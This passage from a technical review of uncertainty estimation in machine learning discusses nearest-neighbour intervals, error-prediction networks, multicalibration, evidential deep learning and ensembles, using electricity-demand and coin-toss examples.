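Scaling the intervals by neighbours worked no better than scaling them by the model's own variation across repeated runs, and for mode 2 the median interval was as wide as with no scaling. Lei-Cramer and colleagues recommend neighbours when repeated runs take too much computation, but they tested scaling by variation only with 30 runs. Their argument is stronger for a model that always gives the same answer for the same input, because it has no variation to measure.

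### Inspection, search time and many inputs

These methods still have the advantage that users can inspect similar cases. *Fast and Interpretable Machine Learning Modelling of Atmospheric Molecular Clusters* (2025) displays the five nearest neighbours of a molecular structure so that a chemist can check whether they make sense, and it also derives its error bars from the neighbours. Similarly, a grid operator could look at the past evenings behind a wide interval and notice, say, that half of them were public holidays.

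Kabir and colleagues give up part of this advantage in their last step, because the final network outputs a bound without any search and isn't forced to match the neighbours' outcomes exactly. Their plotting script shows the cases similar to a training case, but for a new evening the user would have to repeat the search. The bound from those neighbours might differ from the network's, and then the neighbours wouldn't explain the interval the operator received.

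Kabir and colleagues train a final network because searching is slow. Comparing every pair of cases in ten years of hourly records takes about 7.7 billion comparisons, each over all the inputs. Lei-Cramer and colleagues speed up the search by organizing the training cases in a tree, so the time for one search grows only with the logarithm of the number of cases. A similar tree could probably handle Kabir and colleagues' weights, which are fixed during any one search. *Activation-Space Uncertainty Quantification for Pretrained Networks* uses an approximate search that avoids checking every stored case. Brophy and Lowd found that using only the first few percent of the trees in their model made predictions 10 to 100 times faster, often with little loss of quality. With such methods, many users could keep the search and do without the final network.

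Having many inputs is a harder problem than search time. Suppose an operator accepts a past hour only if each input differs from the new case by at most 10% of that input's range, and that the inputs are independent and evenly spread. Of 87,600 hours, about 3,500 qualify if there are two inputs, about six if there are six, and most likely none if there are ten. *VERaiPHY* (2026), a guide to machine learning in physics, notes that nearest-neighbour methods become less effective in high dimensions.

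*RareCP* (2026), which retrieves errors from similar states of a time series, gives a formula for how the error of the estimated distribution grows. With $K$ neighbours out of $n$ cases in $d$ dimensions, and if the distribution changes smoothly, the main terms are proportional to

$$K^{-1/2} + \left(\frac{K}{n}\right)^{1/d}.$$

Using more neighbours reduces the chance variation in the first term, but the added neighbours are further away, which increases the second. Ignoring constants, with 87,600 cases the two terms balance at about 0.06 each in two dimensions and 0.39 each in ten. The relevant dimension is that of the patterns in the data, so four recent demand values that usually move together may add little more than one dimension.

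The best argument for weighting inputs by sensitivity is that an input with a weight near zero drops out of the search, which reduces the effective dimension and allows closer matches on the inputs that matter. But if the weights rely on prediction sensitivity alone, they may also drop the input that controls the noise. Reducing the number of inputs in other ways carries the same risk. *ElemeNet* (2026), which predicts molecular properties, measures distances between a network's internal representations of molecules and warns that the results depend entirely on the quality of those representations. Training a network only to predict the average does little to make it represent what affects the spread.

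When data are sparse, a large distance to the nearest past cases is a warning sign. *A Conformal Prediction Framework for Uncertainty Quantification in Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2025) uses the average distance to the nearest training cases as an uncertainty score and then applies a conformal correction. Kabir and colleagues train an additional network to predict how dense the training cases are around an input. Such measures help because the spread of outcomes alone can be misleading. On the first evening of an unprecedented heat wave, the nearest past cases might all be ordinary warm evenings with very similar demand. Their outcomes would give a narrow interval, and only their distance would indicate that the interval is unreliable.

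## Can a network learn its uncertainty from its own errors?

Kabir and colleagues use an error predictor only to help choose similar past cases, but its output can also serve directly as the uncertainty estimate. The main network forecasts a new evening's electricity demand, and the error predictor, trained on the main network's recorded errors, predicts how far off that forecast will be. What the predicted error means depends on the error measure used in training and on which examples the recorded errors come from.

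### Signed, absolute and squared errors

Signed errors average to zero when a forecast is unbiased, however large the individual errors are, so their average can't measure uncertainty. It can still help improve the forecast: if the errors average 40 MW on a certain kind of evening, the forecast is biased by 40 MW on those evenings, and the user should correct it.

Absolute and squared errors keep the size and drop the sign. Write $f(x)$ for the prediction, $\mu(x)$ for the true mean and $\sigma^2(x)$ for the variance of the noise. The expected squared error is then

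$$\mathbb{E}\big[(y-f(x))^2\big] = \sigma^2(x) + \big(f(x)-\mu(x)\big)^2.$$

An error predictor trained on squared errors estimates the variance of the noise plus the square of the network's own mistake. If the noise has a standard deviation of 73 MW and the forecast is 40 MW too high, the square root of this sum rises from 73 to 83 MW. The mean absolute error rises from 58 to 67 MW, but it can't be separated as simply into noise and the network's mistake. Bad records distort absolute errors less, though. A faulty meter reading that is off by 1,000 MW gives a squared error of a million, when the usual value is about 5,000.

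### The likelihood already fits squared errors

A network trained on the Gaussian NLL already learns to predict its own errors, because its variance output settles near the average squared error on similar inputs. Fitting the squared errors by ordinary regression has the same optimum.

The two losses weigh mistakes differently. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 10 MW in calm hours and 100 MW in volatile ones, and an error predictor doubles the variance in both. Ordinary regression on the squared errors penalizes the mistake in volatile hours 10,000 times as much, so training may do little to correct the one in calm hours. The NLL rises by 0.097 in either case, which makes it a sensible loss even for a separate error predictor.

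The more important difference between methods is whether the errors also change how much each example counts when training the mean. Under the plain NLL they do, and with a separate error predictor they don't. Gurevich and Stuke (2017), in *Pairing an arbitrary regressor with an artificial neural network estimating aleatoric uncertainty*, let the user choose something in between. They train a predictor and an uncertainty network together on the loss

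$$\ell\,a(z) + \lambda\,b(z),$$

where $\ell$ is the predictor's loss on one example, $z$ is the uncertainty network's output, $a$ is an increasing function and $b$ a decreasing one. A large $z$ stands for high certainty and makes the predictor's error count for more. A small $z$ makes it count for less, at the price of a larger second term. At the optimum, the expected loss for similar inputs is $-\lambda b'(z)/a'(z)$, so a user can calculate it from $z$. This works for squared error, absolute error or any other positive loss, without assuming a distribution for the noise.

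With squared error, $a(z)=z$, $b(z)=-\ln z$ and $\lambda=1$, the joint loss is twice the Gaussian NLL, apart from a constant, and $z$ is the inverse of the variance. For other values of $\lambda$, substituting $z=\lambda w$ gives $\lambda(\ell w-\ln w)$ plus a constant, which is the same loss multiplied by $\lambda$. Any effect of $\lambda$ in this version must therefore come from the course of training, not from a different optimum.

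Gurevich and Stuke's other version, with $a(z)=-\ln(1-z)$ and $z$ between 0 and 1, does change the weighting. Once $z$ has adapted, an input with average loss $L$ gets a weight of $\ln(1+\lambda/L)$ in the training of the mean. At $\lambda=0.1$, the heat-wave evening with an error of 1 gets a weight of 0.095, and the mild night with an error of 0.01 gets 6.9. Multiplying each weight by its error gives forces of 0.095 and 0.069, which is nearly the balance that β-NLL reaches at $\beta=0.5$. The weighting approaches the equal weights of squared error when $\lambda$ is very large and the weighting of the NLL when $\lambda$ is very small.

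In one of Gurevich and Stuke's tests, 80% of the data lay in two narrow strips of pure noise and the rest followed a clean curve. A network trained on squared error fitted the curve badly, while their pair with $\lambda=0.05$ fitted it well. On the Boston housing data, the typical error was nearly the same for their pair (3.76) and the NLL (3.79). They also measured the error that remained as they removed the most uncertain predictions one by one. This error averaged 2.15 for their pair and 2.40 for the NLL, so the pair was better at ranking its predictions by reliability.

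### Why training errors mislead

Errors on the training data are too small. In Oviedo's network, they were about half the size of the test errors. Less obviously, training errors can also be smallest where the prediction is worst.

Linear regression shows this exactly. Each training example has a leverage $h$ between 0 and 1, which measures how strongly its own outcome pulls the fitted line towards itself. If the noise has a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the error on the training example has a standard deviation of $\sigma\sqrt{1-h}$, but the error on a new outcome at the same input has one of $\sigma\sqrt{1+h}$. With $\sigma$ at 73 MW, two kinds of evening might look like this:

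| Evening | Leverage | Typical training error | Typical error on a new outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, with many similar ones in the records | 0.05 | 71 MW | 75 MW |
| The only severe heat wave in the records | 0.90 | 23 MW | 101 MW |

An error predictor trained on the training errors would predict the smallest errors for heat-wave evenings, even though those evenings carry the highest risk of a large error. A flexible neural network can fit an isolated example closely, much as a linear regression does.

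The remedy is to compute each error with a network that did not train on that example. One can set some data aside for this, but that leaves less for training the predictor. Cross-validation avoids this problem by splitting the data into, say, five parts, training five networks that each leave out one part, and recording each network's errors on the part it left out. These networks had only 80% of the data, so their errors tend to be slightly larger than the final network's. Overestimating the uncertainty in this way is safer than underestimating it. For hourly demand, one should leave out whole weeks at a time, because neighbouring hours are so alike that a random split would put near-copies of the held-out examples in the training data.

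### Subtracting the noise

*DEUP* (Direct Epistemic Uncertainty Prediction; Lahlou, Jain and colleagues, 2021) defines epistemic uncertainty as excess risk, the predictor's expected loss minus the lowest expected loss that any predictor could achieve. For squared error, this is the term $(f(x)-\mu(x))^2$ above. To estimate it, DEUP trains an error predictor $e(x)$ on held-out errors and subtracts an estimate $a(x)$ of the noise, giving $e(x)-a(x)$.

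The usual alternative is to train several networks and measure how much they disagree. But if they all make the same mistake, their disagreement is small. A record of actual errors includes these shared mistakes.

The difficulty is finding $a(x)$. A laboratory can repeat an experiment and measure how much the results vary, but a grid operator can't repeat an evening under the same conditions. Setting $a(x)$ to zero gives an upper bound on the epistemic uncertainty. The bound is enough for ranking inputs if the noise is about the same for all of them, but the noise in electricity demand varies.

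The subtraction is also sensitive to mistakes in the estimated noise variance. In the example where the forecast is 40 MW too high, the expected squared error is 6,929 and the noise variance is 5,329. The difference is 1,600, the square of the 40 MW error. If the estimated noise variance is 10% too high, the calculated error falls to 33 MW. If it is 30% too high, the calculated error is almost zero.

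Lahlou and colleagues designed DEUP mainly for programs that choose which data to collect next. In that setting, the network's error on each new example can be measured before the network trains on it, which makes it a held-out error. After training, the network's error on that example usually drops, so the recorded error is out of date. The error predictor therefore also receives information about the current training set, such as how much training data lies near the input and how much a probabilistic model's predictions vary there. In their tests, the input alone was not enough.

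In one experiment, researchers trained a classifier on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of ten kinds of object, and tested it on pictures of house numbers, which belong to none of the ten. To create held-out errors of a similar kind, they also trained classifiers with whole classes of objects left out. The rank correlation between the estimated uncertainty and the actual error was 0.426 for DEUP and 0.381 for an ensemble of networks. It was 0.378 for DUE, whose variance estimate was one of DEUP's inputs, so training on errors and adding the density improved on that estimate somewhat. DEUP and the ensemble both scored 0.933 at separating house numbers from the familiar objects.

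This is a modest success for error prediction, but it isn't evidence for subtracting the noise, because Lahlou and colleagues set the noise to zero in that experiment. They also set it to zero when they used DEUP to search for the maximum of noiseless test functions. In ten dimensions, DEUP reached the maximum in all three runs, while a standard method got stuck at lower peaks. Training DEUP with these extra inputs takes about as much computation as training an ensemble of five networks.

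### Error maps and sub-networks

For image tasks, an error predictor can produce a map of expected errors. *SLURP* does this for networks that estimate distances from photographs. It freezes the main network and trains a side network on the photograph and the predicted distances. The side network needs the predicted distances because errors concentrate along the edges of objects in the distance map, and it needs the photograph because errors also concentrate at small or distant objects that the map misses.

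The target is $\tanh(\lambda|y-f(x)|)$, which keeps very large errors from dominating, but one can't convert the output back to an average error in metres. With $\lambda=1$, pixels that are always off by 1 metre have an average target of 0.76. Pixels that are exact half the time and off by 2 metres otherwise have an average target of 0.48, although their average error is also 1 metre.

*SLURP* evaluates the uncertainty maps by removing pixels step by step, starting with the most uncertain, and measuring the error that remains. It then repeats this starting with the pixels that have the largest errors. The area between the two resulting error curves is called the area under the sparsification error (AUSE), and lower is better. On KITTI, a set of German street scenes, the AUSE was 1.68 for both SLURP and an ensemble of three networks, and 1.89 for a single network trained by likelihood. SLURP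 and its main network together have 87 million parameters and take 88 milliseconds per image, compared with 282 million parameters and 286 milliseconds for the ensemble.

That is a large saving, but SLURP appears to learn from the main network's errors on its own training images, which are probably smaller than its errors on new images. AUSE can't reveal this problem because it depends only on how the uncertainty estimates rank the pixels. SLURP also did badly on street scenes from another dataset, Cityscapes. It scored 0.400 at separating reliable pixels from unreliable ones, where chance is 0.5, and the ensemble scored 0.501. After further training on Cityscapes, SLURP scored 0.849 and the ensemble scored 0.856.

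The second-moment loss needs no additional network. Sicking, Akila and colleagues (2021), in *A Novel Regression Loss for Non-Parametric Uncertainty Optimization*, start from dropout, which switches off random parts of a network and so turns it into many sub-networks. A common method takes the spread of the sub-networks' predictions as the uncertainty. But normal training pushes every sub-network towards the same outcome, which shrinks the spread. Their loss instead trains only the full network, $f$, to predict the outcome, and trains each sub-network, $\tilde f$, to differ from it by the size of its error:

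$$(f(x)-y)^2 + c\,\Big(|\tilde f(x)-f(x)|-|f(x)-y|\Big)^2.$$

The constant $c$ weights the second term, which changes the sub-network's prediction but treats the full network's prediction as fixed. Errors therefore don't reweight the mean as they do under the NLL, although the two predictions share weights. The distance between the two predictions that minimizes this squared loss is the mean absolute error, which is smaller than the standard deviation.

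Sicking and colleagues tested the second-moment loss on 13 standard regression datasets. On ordinary test data, a network trained with it was as well calibrated as a network trained by likelihood or an ensemble of five such networks. When they tested on a range of inputs or outcomes missing from the training data, the single likelihood network did worse, but the network trained with the second-moment loss still did as well as the ensemble. It overestimated the uncertainty on three datasets. For someone who already uses dropout, the loss looks like an easy improvement.

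### Two recent tests

In *Enhancing Neuro-Oncology Through Self-Assessing Deep Learning Models*, Zhou (2025) added an uncertainty output to a network that outlines brain tumours in scans. At each training step, the method marks every voxel (a three-dimensional pixel) as right or wrong and smooths this error map over blocks of 27 voxels. It then trains the uncertainty output to match the smoothed map in both size and pattern.

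On validation scans, the correlation between the uncertainty and the smoothed errors was 0.634, and 0.750 for a version that also outlines healthy parts of the brain. The extra output hardly affected the outlines. The overlap score for the whole tumour was 0.909 with it and 0.910 without it.

The comparison with other methods is weak because Zhou took those methods' correlations, between 0.64 and 0.74, from other papers instead of running the methods on the same scans. The published loss counts only voxels inside the true tumour, so the uncertainty output gets no training on healthy tissue that the network wrongly marks as tumour. The loss also adds the correlation, which training would then push down, so the actual code presumably subtracts it.

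*Error Aware Distribution Prediction for Lightweight Implicit Neural Representations* (Li, Balla and Levine, 2026) studies networks that compress scientific data. Such a network takes a position in a three-dimensional scan or simulation and returns the value there. The data contain no noise in the usual sense, so the uncertainty only has to indicate where the compressed version is wrong. The network's training errors are also the errors users will encounter, because they will query the same points that it trained on.

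Their network divides the possible values into 256 bins and outputs a probability for each. The mean of this distribution is the prediction and its variance is the uncertainty. They trained it either on cross-entropy, which is the log score for the correct bin, or on the squared error of the mean. They also trained networks on the Gaussian NLL. The table gives the AUSE in units of 0.0001:

| Data | Cross-entropy | Squared error | Gaussian NLL |
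|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated mixing of two fluids | 22.1 | 57.5 | 35.8 |
| Simulated magnetic fields | 2.46 | 2.72 | 7.95 |
| CT scan of a bonsai tree | 2.61 | 2.65 | 5.47 |
| Scan of an aneurysm | 0.03 | 4.16 | 2.24 |

Cross-entropy ranked errors better than squared error did on all four, although the gap for the bonsai is negligible. Squared error reproduced the data more accurately on three of the four. Both results are expected, because the squared error of the mean rewards accuracy but does not constrain the distribution's spread.

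Li and colleagues did not test a separate error predictor, which would be a natural alternative. Whoever compresses the data can calculate all the errors exactly and train a small network to predict them.

### When can an error predictor beat a classifier's own estimate?

A classifier's predicted probabilities imply an expected loss. If it forecasts a 70% chance of rain and that probability is correct, its expected Brier score is 0.21, which is the Brier score's entropy $H(0.7)$. *When does a predictor know its own loss?* (Gollakota, Gopalan and colleagues, 2025) examines when an error predictor can improve on this estimate. Its main analysis covers only yes-or-no outcomes and proper losses.

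For an outcome $y$ of 0 or 1 and a forecast $p$, the tangent construction of proper losses gives

$$\ell(y,p) = H(p) + (y-p)\,H'(p).$$

The difference between the actual loss and the self-estimate is therefore $(y-p)H'(p)$, and $H'(p)$ is known once the classifier outputs $p$. So if an error predictor can predict where the loss will exceed $H(p)$, it can also predict where the outcome will on average be above or below $p$, which means the forecast is biased for those inputs.

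The name for this kind of bias is a violation of multicalibration. Ordinary calibration is a weaker requirement, which a forecaster can meet by always stating the long-run average, as *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) points out. Multicalibration requires the stated probabilities to match the observed frequencies within many groups as well, such as winter days or days with a west wind. In the formal definition, each test is a function $c$ of the input and the forecast, with values between −1 and 1, and the multicalibration error is the largest value of

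$$\big|\,\mathbb{E}[(y-p)\,c\,]\,\big|$$

over a chosen class of tests. A test that equals 1 on winter days with a 70% forecast, and 0 otherwise, checks that group. The true probabilities pass every such test, as *Sample-Efficient Omniprediction for Proper Losses* (2025) notes.

Let the advantage of an error predictor be the amount by which its mean squared error in predicting the loss is lower than the self-estimate's. Let $A$ be the largest advantage within some class of error predictors, and $A'$ the largest within a slightly wider class that also blends each of them with the self-estimate. Let $M$ be the multicalibration error for tests of the form $(e-H(p))H'(p)$, where $e$ is an error predictor from the original class. The theorem is

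$$\tfrac12 A \;\le\; M \;\le\; \sqrt{A'}.$$

If some error predictor has an advantage, the classifier violates multicalibration. The converse holds when the violation is on one of these tests.

Suppose a classifier forecasts 70% every day. Half the days have a west wind and rain on 90% of them, and the other half have an east wind and rain on 50%. The classifier is calibrated overall, but an error predictor that uses the wind direction can beat its self-estimate:

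| Wind | Frequency of rain | Self-estimate of loss | Actual expected loss | Expected loss after correcting the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| West | 90% | 0.21 | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| East | 50% | 0.21 | 0.29 | 0.25 |

The advantage is $0.08^2=0.0064$. But the wind direction would be more useful in the classifier itself. If the classifier used it to forecast 90% and 50%, its average loss would fall from 0.21 to 0.17, and its self-estimates would be correct, so the error predictor could not improve on them.

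With the Brier score, comparing an error predictor with the self-estimate can't reveal bias in forecasts of 50%. Such a forecast scores 0.25 whether it rains or not, so the self-estimate is exactly right even if it rains every day. In the formula, $H'(0.5)$ is zero, and close to one half the factor is small, so even a serious bias gives an error predictor little advantage. Failing to beat the self-estimate therefore doesn't prove that the forecasts are good. Gollakota and colleagues suggest repeating the check with several proper losses that miss bias at different probabilities.

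Their experiments used two public datasets, one on credit-card defaults and one on a bank's marketing calls. They trained six types of classifier, and four types of error predictor that received the inputs and the classifier's forecast. They measured multicalibration error as the worst calibration error among 13 or 15 groups of people, defined by features such as occupation and education.

Error predictors had a larger advantage over classifiers with a larger multicalibration error. Within the poorly calibrated classifiers (a decision tree, a support vector machine and naive Bayes), the advantage was also larger in the groups with worse calibration. For logistic regression, random forests and neural networks, the advantage was negligible in every group. These results agree with the theorem, although the worst error among a few preselected groups only roughly approximates $M$, which depends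 on the error predictors and on $H'$.

### New information or a fault to fix

An error predictor can have an advantage when it uses information that the classifier lacked. Gollakota and colleagues give the example of a hospital that uses a network trained elsewhere to read X-rays. The hospital also has its patients' medical histories, which may show where the network tends to go wrong. An error predictor can also have an advantage with the same inputs if the classifier is a weak one, such as naive Bayes, because a more flexible predictor can find patterns that the classifier missed.

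In both cases the error predictor also shows how to improve the forecasts. If the medical history predicts where the network's loss will be high, it also helps predict the disease, except in the blind spot. Someone who can change the forecasts should usually do so, because the improved classifier gives good estimates for many different losses, whereas an error predictor must be retrained for each one. However, *Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration* (2026) notes that most methods for this repair require examples that the original classifier did not train on. In some earlier tests, simpler calibration methods achieved better multicalibration than holding back data for a separate repair.

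An error predictor is still useful for deciding which cases to hand to a person. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) applies the theorem to classifiers that can decline to answer, and links how well they rank their answers to how well one can predict their mistakes.

The theorem also applies to networks with one head that makes the prediction and another that estimates its loss. The second head uses features already computed for the first. If, at the end of training, it estimates the loss clearly better than the self-estimate does, the first head is not using those features properly. The second head may still have helped during training by exposing such faults, much as the critic in a generative adversarial network helps to train the generator.

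In regression, unlike yes-or-no prediction, the mean doesn't determine the spread. A yes-or-no outcome with a probability of 70% must have a variance of 0.21, so a correct probability leaves nothing more to learn about the spread. But electricity demand can vary more or less around the same mean, as the example of broken cloud showed, so even a perfect prediction of the mean leaves the error to be estimated. A network that outputs only a mean lacks that estimate, and an error predictor supplies it. An error predictor also adds information in image tasks where the network gives no probabilities. For example, Segment Anything, a widely used model that outlines objects in images, has an additional output that predicts how well each outline will match the true one.

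If a regression network already outputs a variance, a user can train an error predictor on held-out squared errors and compare its estimates with the network's variances on fresh data. If the error predictor is clearly more accurate, the network's variance is wrong for some inputs. The user can then give the original network any extra inputs that the error predictor had, retrain it and repeat the comparison. If the advantage disappears, one network is enough. If it remains, the loss or the training procedure is probably the cause, and the error predictor's estimate is better to use until that is fixed.

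## Can any loss teach a network what it has not learned?

A proper loss rewards a network for stating the right probabilities, but not for stating how sure it is of them. Suppose one coin has come up heads in 500 of 1,000 tosses, and nobody has tossed a second coin. If we have no reason to favour either side, the best forecast for the next toss is 50% heads for both coins, and every loss that scores a single toss treats the two forecasts alike.

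However, the forecasts rest on very different amounts of knowledge. Suppose all probabilities of heads were equally plausible before any tosses, and each coin now lands heads ten times in a row. The forecast for the first coin should move only to 50.5%, but the forecast for the second should rise to 92%. Someone deciding whether more data would help needs to know how much knowledge the network's 50% is based on.

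### A distribution over distributions

A second-order predictor outputs a distribution over the possible values of the probability itself. For the first coin, 95% of that distribution should lie between 47% and 53%. For the untossed coin, 95% should lie between 2.5% and 97.5%. Both distributions have a mean of 50%.

Evidential classifiers do this for any number of classes. In the standard design, as Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Generalized Evidential Deep Learning*, the network outputs a non-negative amount of evidence $e_k$ for each of $K$ classes. These numbers set the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, whose density at the class probabilities $p_1,\dots,p_K$ is proportional to $\prod_k p_k^{\alpha_k-1}$:

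$$\alpha_k = e_k + 1, \qquad S = \sum_k \alpha_k, \qquad \bar p_k = \frac{\alpha_k}{S}, \qquad u = \frac{K}{S}.$$

Here $\bar p_k$ is the forecast for class $k$ and $u$ is the reported uncertainty. The evidence works like a count of past outcomes. The first coin should get 500 for each side, which makes $u$ 0.002, and the untossed coin should get zero, which makes $u$ 1. The method is appealing because it is fast, since a single run of one network gives both the forecast and the uncertainty. But only the loss can teach the network how much evidence to assign to each class.

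### Why single outcomes are not enough

Strictly proper scores reward a learner for reporting ordinary forecasts faithfully. Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2023) concluded that no loss can do the same for second-order beliefs if it compares the report with one observed outcome. To see why, let $Q$ be the learner's actual belief about a coin, $R$ the distribution that the network reports, and $L(R,y)$ the loss when the toss gives $y$.

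1. If the probability of heads were $p$, the expected loss would be $p\,L(R,\text{heads}) + (1-p)\,L(R,\text{tails})$.
2. Nobody knows $p$, so average this over the belief $Q$. The result is $\bar p\,L(R,\text{heads}) + (1-\bar p)\,L(R,\text{tails})$, where $\bar p$ is the mean of $Q$.
3. The spread of $Q$ has dropped out. Both coins have $\bar p = 0.5$, so any report has the same expected loss for both, and a report that is best for one coin is also best for the other.

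Therefore, no such loss can be strictly proper. The argument also holds when there are more classes or when the outcome is a quantity, because an expected loss depends only on the outcome's overall distribution.

Bengs and colleagues state their theorem too broadly when they say it rules out even merely proper losses under certain conditions. The Brier score of the mean forecast is a counterexample, because with two outcomes it meets their first set of conditions and is proper. But it ignores the spread of the report, so it doesn't help a network learn that spread.

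They trace the problem to missing data. A second-order report should be scored against observed probabilities, but each input has one fixed true distribution, which nobody observes. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) also concludes that loss minimization cannot account for this kind of uncertainty.

### What evidential networks learn instead

There are two obvious ways to turn an ordinary loss into a second-order one. The first applies the loss to the mean forecast, which leaves the amount of evidence undetermined: evidence of 500 for each side scores the same as none. The second averages the loss over the reported distribution. For a coin under the Brier score, with $y$ as 1 for heads and 0 for tails, this average is

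$$\mathbb{E}_{p\sim R}\big[(y-p)^2\big] = (y-\bar p)^2 + \mathrm{Var}_R(p),$$

where $\bar p$ is now the mean of the report. Any spread simply adds to the loss. The best report puts everything on a single value, as if the network had seen infinitely many tosses. Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024), in *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?*, prove this for convex losses in general. When they trained small networks this way, the parameters were still growing after 15,000 passes through the data.

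Evidential methods therefore usually add a penalty, $\lambda$ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the report to a uniform distribution. Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, worked out what the penalized loss rewards. With the log score and true class probabilities $q_k$, the optimum is

$$\alpha_k = 1 + \frac{q_k}{\lambda}.$$

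With this loss, the reported epistemic uncertainty does not depend on the number of training examples. For a fair coin, $\lambda = 0.01$ gives a 95% range of 40% to 60% for the probability of heads, and $\lambda = 0.001$ gives 47% to 53%, whether the data contain ten tosses or ten million. Shen and colleagues found that when they trained image classifiers on more data, test accuracy rose but the reported epistemic uncertainty stayed almost constant.

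Jürgens and colleagues drew 100 training sets from a known process, trained an ordinary network on each, and measured how much the forecasts varied. They then tried six values of $\lambda$ in evidential networks, and none brought the networks' uncertainty estimates close to that variation. They describe the penalty as setting an "uncertainty budget" for the training data as a whole, so a user can compare the estimates for two inputs but can't rely on the size of either one.

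Regression has the same problem. In 2020 Amini and colleagues proposed a network that outputs a distribution over the mean and variance of a Gaussian. Its output $\nu$ is the number of observations that supposedly support the mean, so the variance of the mean is the noise variance divided by $\nu$. Suppose the forecast for an evening's electricity demand has a total standard deviation of 73 MW. With $\nu = 1$, noise and uncertainty about the mean each have a standard deviation of 52 MW. With $\nu = 9$, the noise has a standard deviation of 69 MW and the mean 23 MW. (These don't sum to 73 MW because variances add, not standard deviations.) Both cases can give the same distribution of demand, and therefore the same likelihood.

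Only the penalty can distinguish between them. It multiplies the absolute error by a sum that grows with $\nu$, and lowering $\nu$ while keeping the distribution of demand the same always reduces the penalty. The loss is therefore lowest as $\nu$ approaches zero, where the network would attribute all the variance to ignorance, however much data it had been trained on.

### The case for using evidential networks anyway

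Liu and colleagues defend the approach as a generalized form of Bayesian updating, in which pseudo-counts from the network replace observed counts. The form is right, since for a single coin tossed $n$ times, setting $\lambda = 1/n$ gives exactly the Bayesian answer. But one value of $\lambda$ has to serve every input, and most inputs occur only once, so the loss contains no information about how much relevant data the network has for each. Liu and colleagues accept that the reported uncertainty does not vanish with unlimited data. They interpret it as uncertainty about the class probabilities for a given set of weights, which excludes uncertainty about the weights.

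A more modest defence is that the uncertainty estimates are useful even if they're wrong. *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model* (2026), which models how people click on search results, accepts the theoretical criticism and treats evidential learning as a heuristic. It uses a penalty that favours spread and stops training early, before the distribution collapses to a point. That may work well enough in practice, but the distribution's width depends partly on when training stopped.

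Evidential networks tend to be good at flagging inputs unlike the training data. Shen and colleagues explain that training pushes the total evidence up to about $1/\lambda$ on familiar inputs, while it may stay lower elsewhere, so the total can serve as a familiarity score even if it doesn't measure the network's uncertainty accurately. In their tests on CIFAR-10, detection was always better with a smaller $\lambda$, down to 0.0001. This is to be expected of a familiarity score, but lowering $\lambda$ to improve detection is a strange way to set a measure of ignorance.

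Recent work has mostly accepted the criticism. The thesis *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) notes that evidential uncertainty often fails to fall as data accumulate. *Can we trust our models?* (2026) calls evidential learning unsuitable for properly measuring epistemic uncertainty and proposes a calibration test for any second-order classifier. It therefore seems reasonable to use evidence to rank inputs, but not to interpret it as a number of observations.

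### Priors and disagreement

Bengs and colleagues conclude that learning second-order uncertainty has to be Bayesian. The extra information is a prior, a distribution over the possible answers before any data arrive. Bayes' rule determines how far each observation should narrow it, so no second-order loss is needed. The ranges above for the two coins came from a uniform prior. Someone who is sure that nearly all coins are fair could start with a prior equivalent to 1,000 tosses, and would be as confident about the untossed coin as someone with a uniform prior is about the tossed one. Until somebody tosses the coin, there are no data that could show this confidence is wrong.

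For a neural network, the prior covers all the weights, and updating it exactly takes far too much computation. The usual substitute is an ensemble of networks trained from different random starting weights, which adds information about how much the result of training varies. *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* (2025) interprets the networks' disagreement as epistemic uncertainty, the expected reduction in loss from learning the true distribution, if each network's forecast is equally likely to be true. Suppose two networks forecast rain at 30% and 70%. Forecasting the average, 50%, has an expected Brier score of 0.25. Learning which network was right would reduce this to 0.21, so the epistemic part is 0.04, the variance of the two forecasts. If both networks forecast 50%, the epistemic part would be zero.

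But disagreement captures only some of this uncertainty. *Position* distinguishes five sources of epistemic uncertainty, including the randomness of training, the sample of data and the limits of the model. Changing only the starting weights mainly reveals the randomness of training. In a test in *Experts Don't Cheat* (Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues, 2024), the true probability in one region varied too quickly with the input for the networks to follow. With a large training set, the ensemble members agreed closely on the wrong answer there. A Gaussian process classifier, a Bayesian method, was just as confident and wrong, because its prior did not allow for such rapid variation.

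Shen and colleagues also capture the uncertainty that comes from the sample of data, by training each network on a different random subset. They then train a single evidential network to reproduce the whole spread of forecasts. This is consistent with the impossibility result because the targets are distributions instead of outcomes. Their method was among the best at detecting unfamiliar images and at predicting which answers were wrong, with the clearest advantage on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes. It still requires training all the networks first, but each new prediction uses only the evidential network.

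### Scoring several outcomes together

The impossibility result covers losses that score one outcome at a time. Two tosses of the same coin reveal more:

| Coin | Two heads | One of each | Two tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tossed 1,000 times | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| Never tossed, all probabilities equally plausible | 33% | 33% | 33% |

For the untossed coin, a first head makes a second more likely. Suppose a forecaster faces many new coins whose probabilities of heads, $p$, are spread evenly from 0 to 1. Treating each toss as an independent 50% chance gives an expected log loss of 1.39 for two tosses, while an honest forecast, which accounts for the spread, gives 1.33. Over ten tosses, the losses are 6.93 and 5.85. The expected loss for a pair depends on the average of $p^2$ as well as the average of $p$, so unlike the loss for a single toss, it depends on the spread of the belief.

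Building on this idea, Osband, Wen and colleagues (2021) prove in *Epistemic Neural Networks* that a network can have a small expected log loss on single outcomes and still lead to decisions no better than random guessing when the reward depends on several outcomes together. They also prove that a small expected joint log loss guarantees nearly optimal decisions. They use the joint loss to evaluate networks after training, but note that with complex inputs, a randomly chosen test group may need to be very large before the joint loss distinguishes networks that the ordinary loss does not.

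The uncertainty comes from the epinet, a small added network that receives the main network's internal features and a random vector $z$. Its output is added to the main network's. One part of the epinet is a random network that stays fixed during training and makes the forecast vary with $z$ from the start. The other part learns to correct the combined output until it fits the data for all likely values of $z$. The forecast should then vary with $z$ mainly where data are scarce. The fixed part is a prior in another form, and Osband and colleagues call its design essential for good performance.

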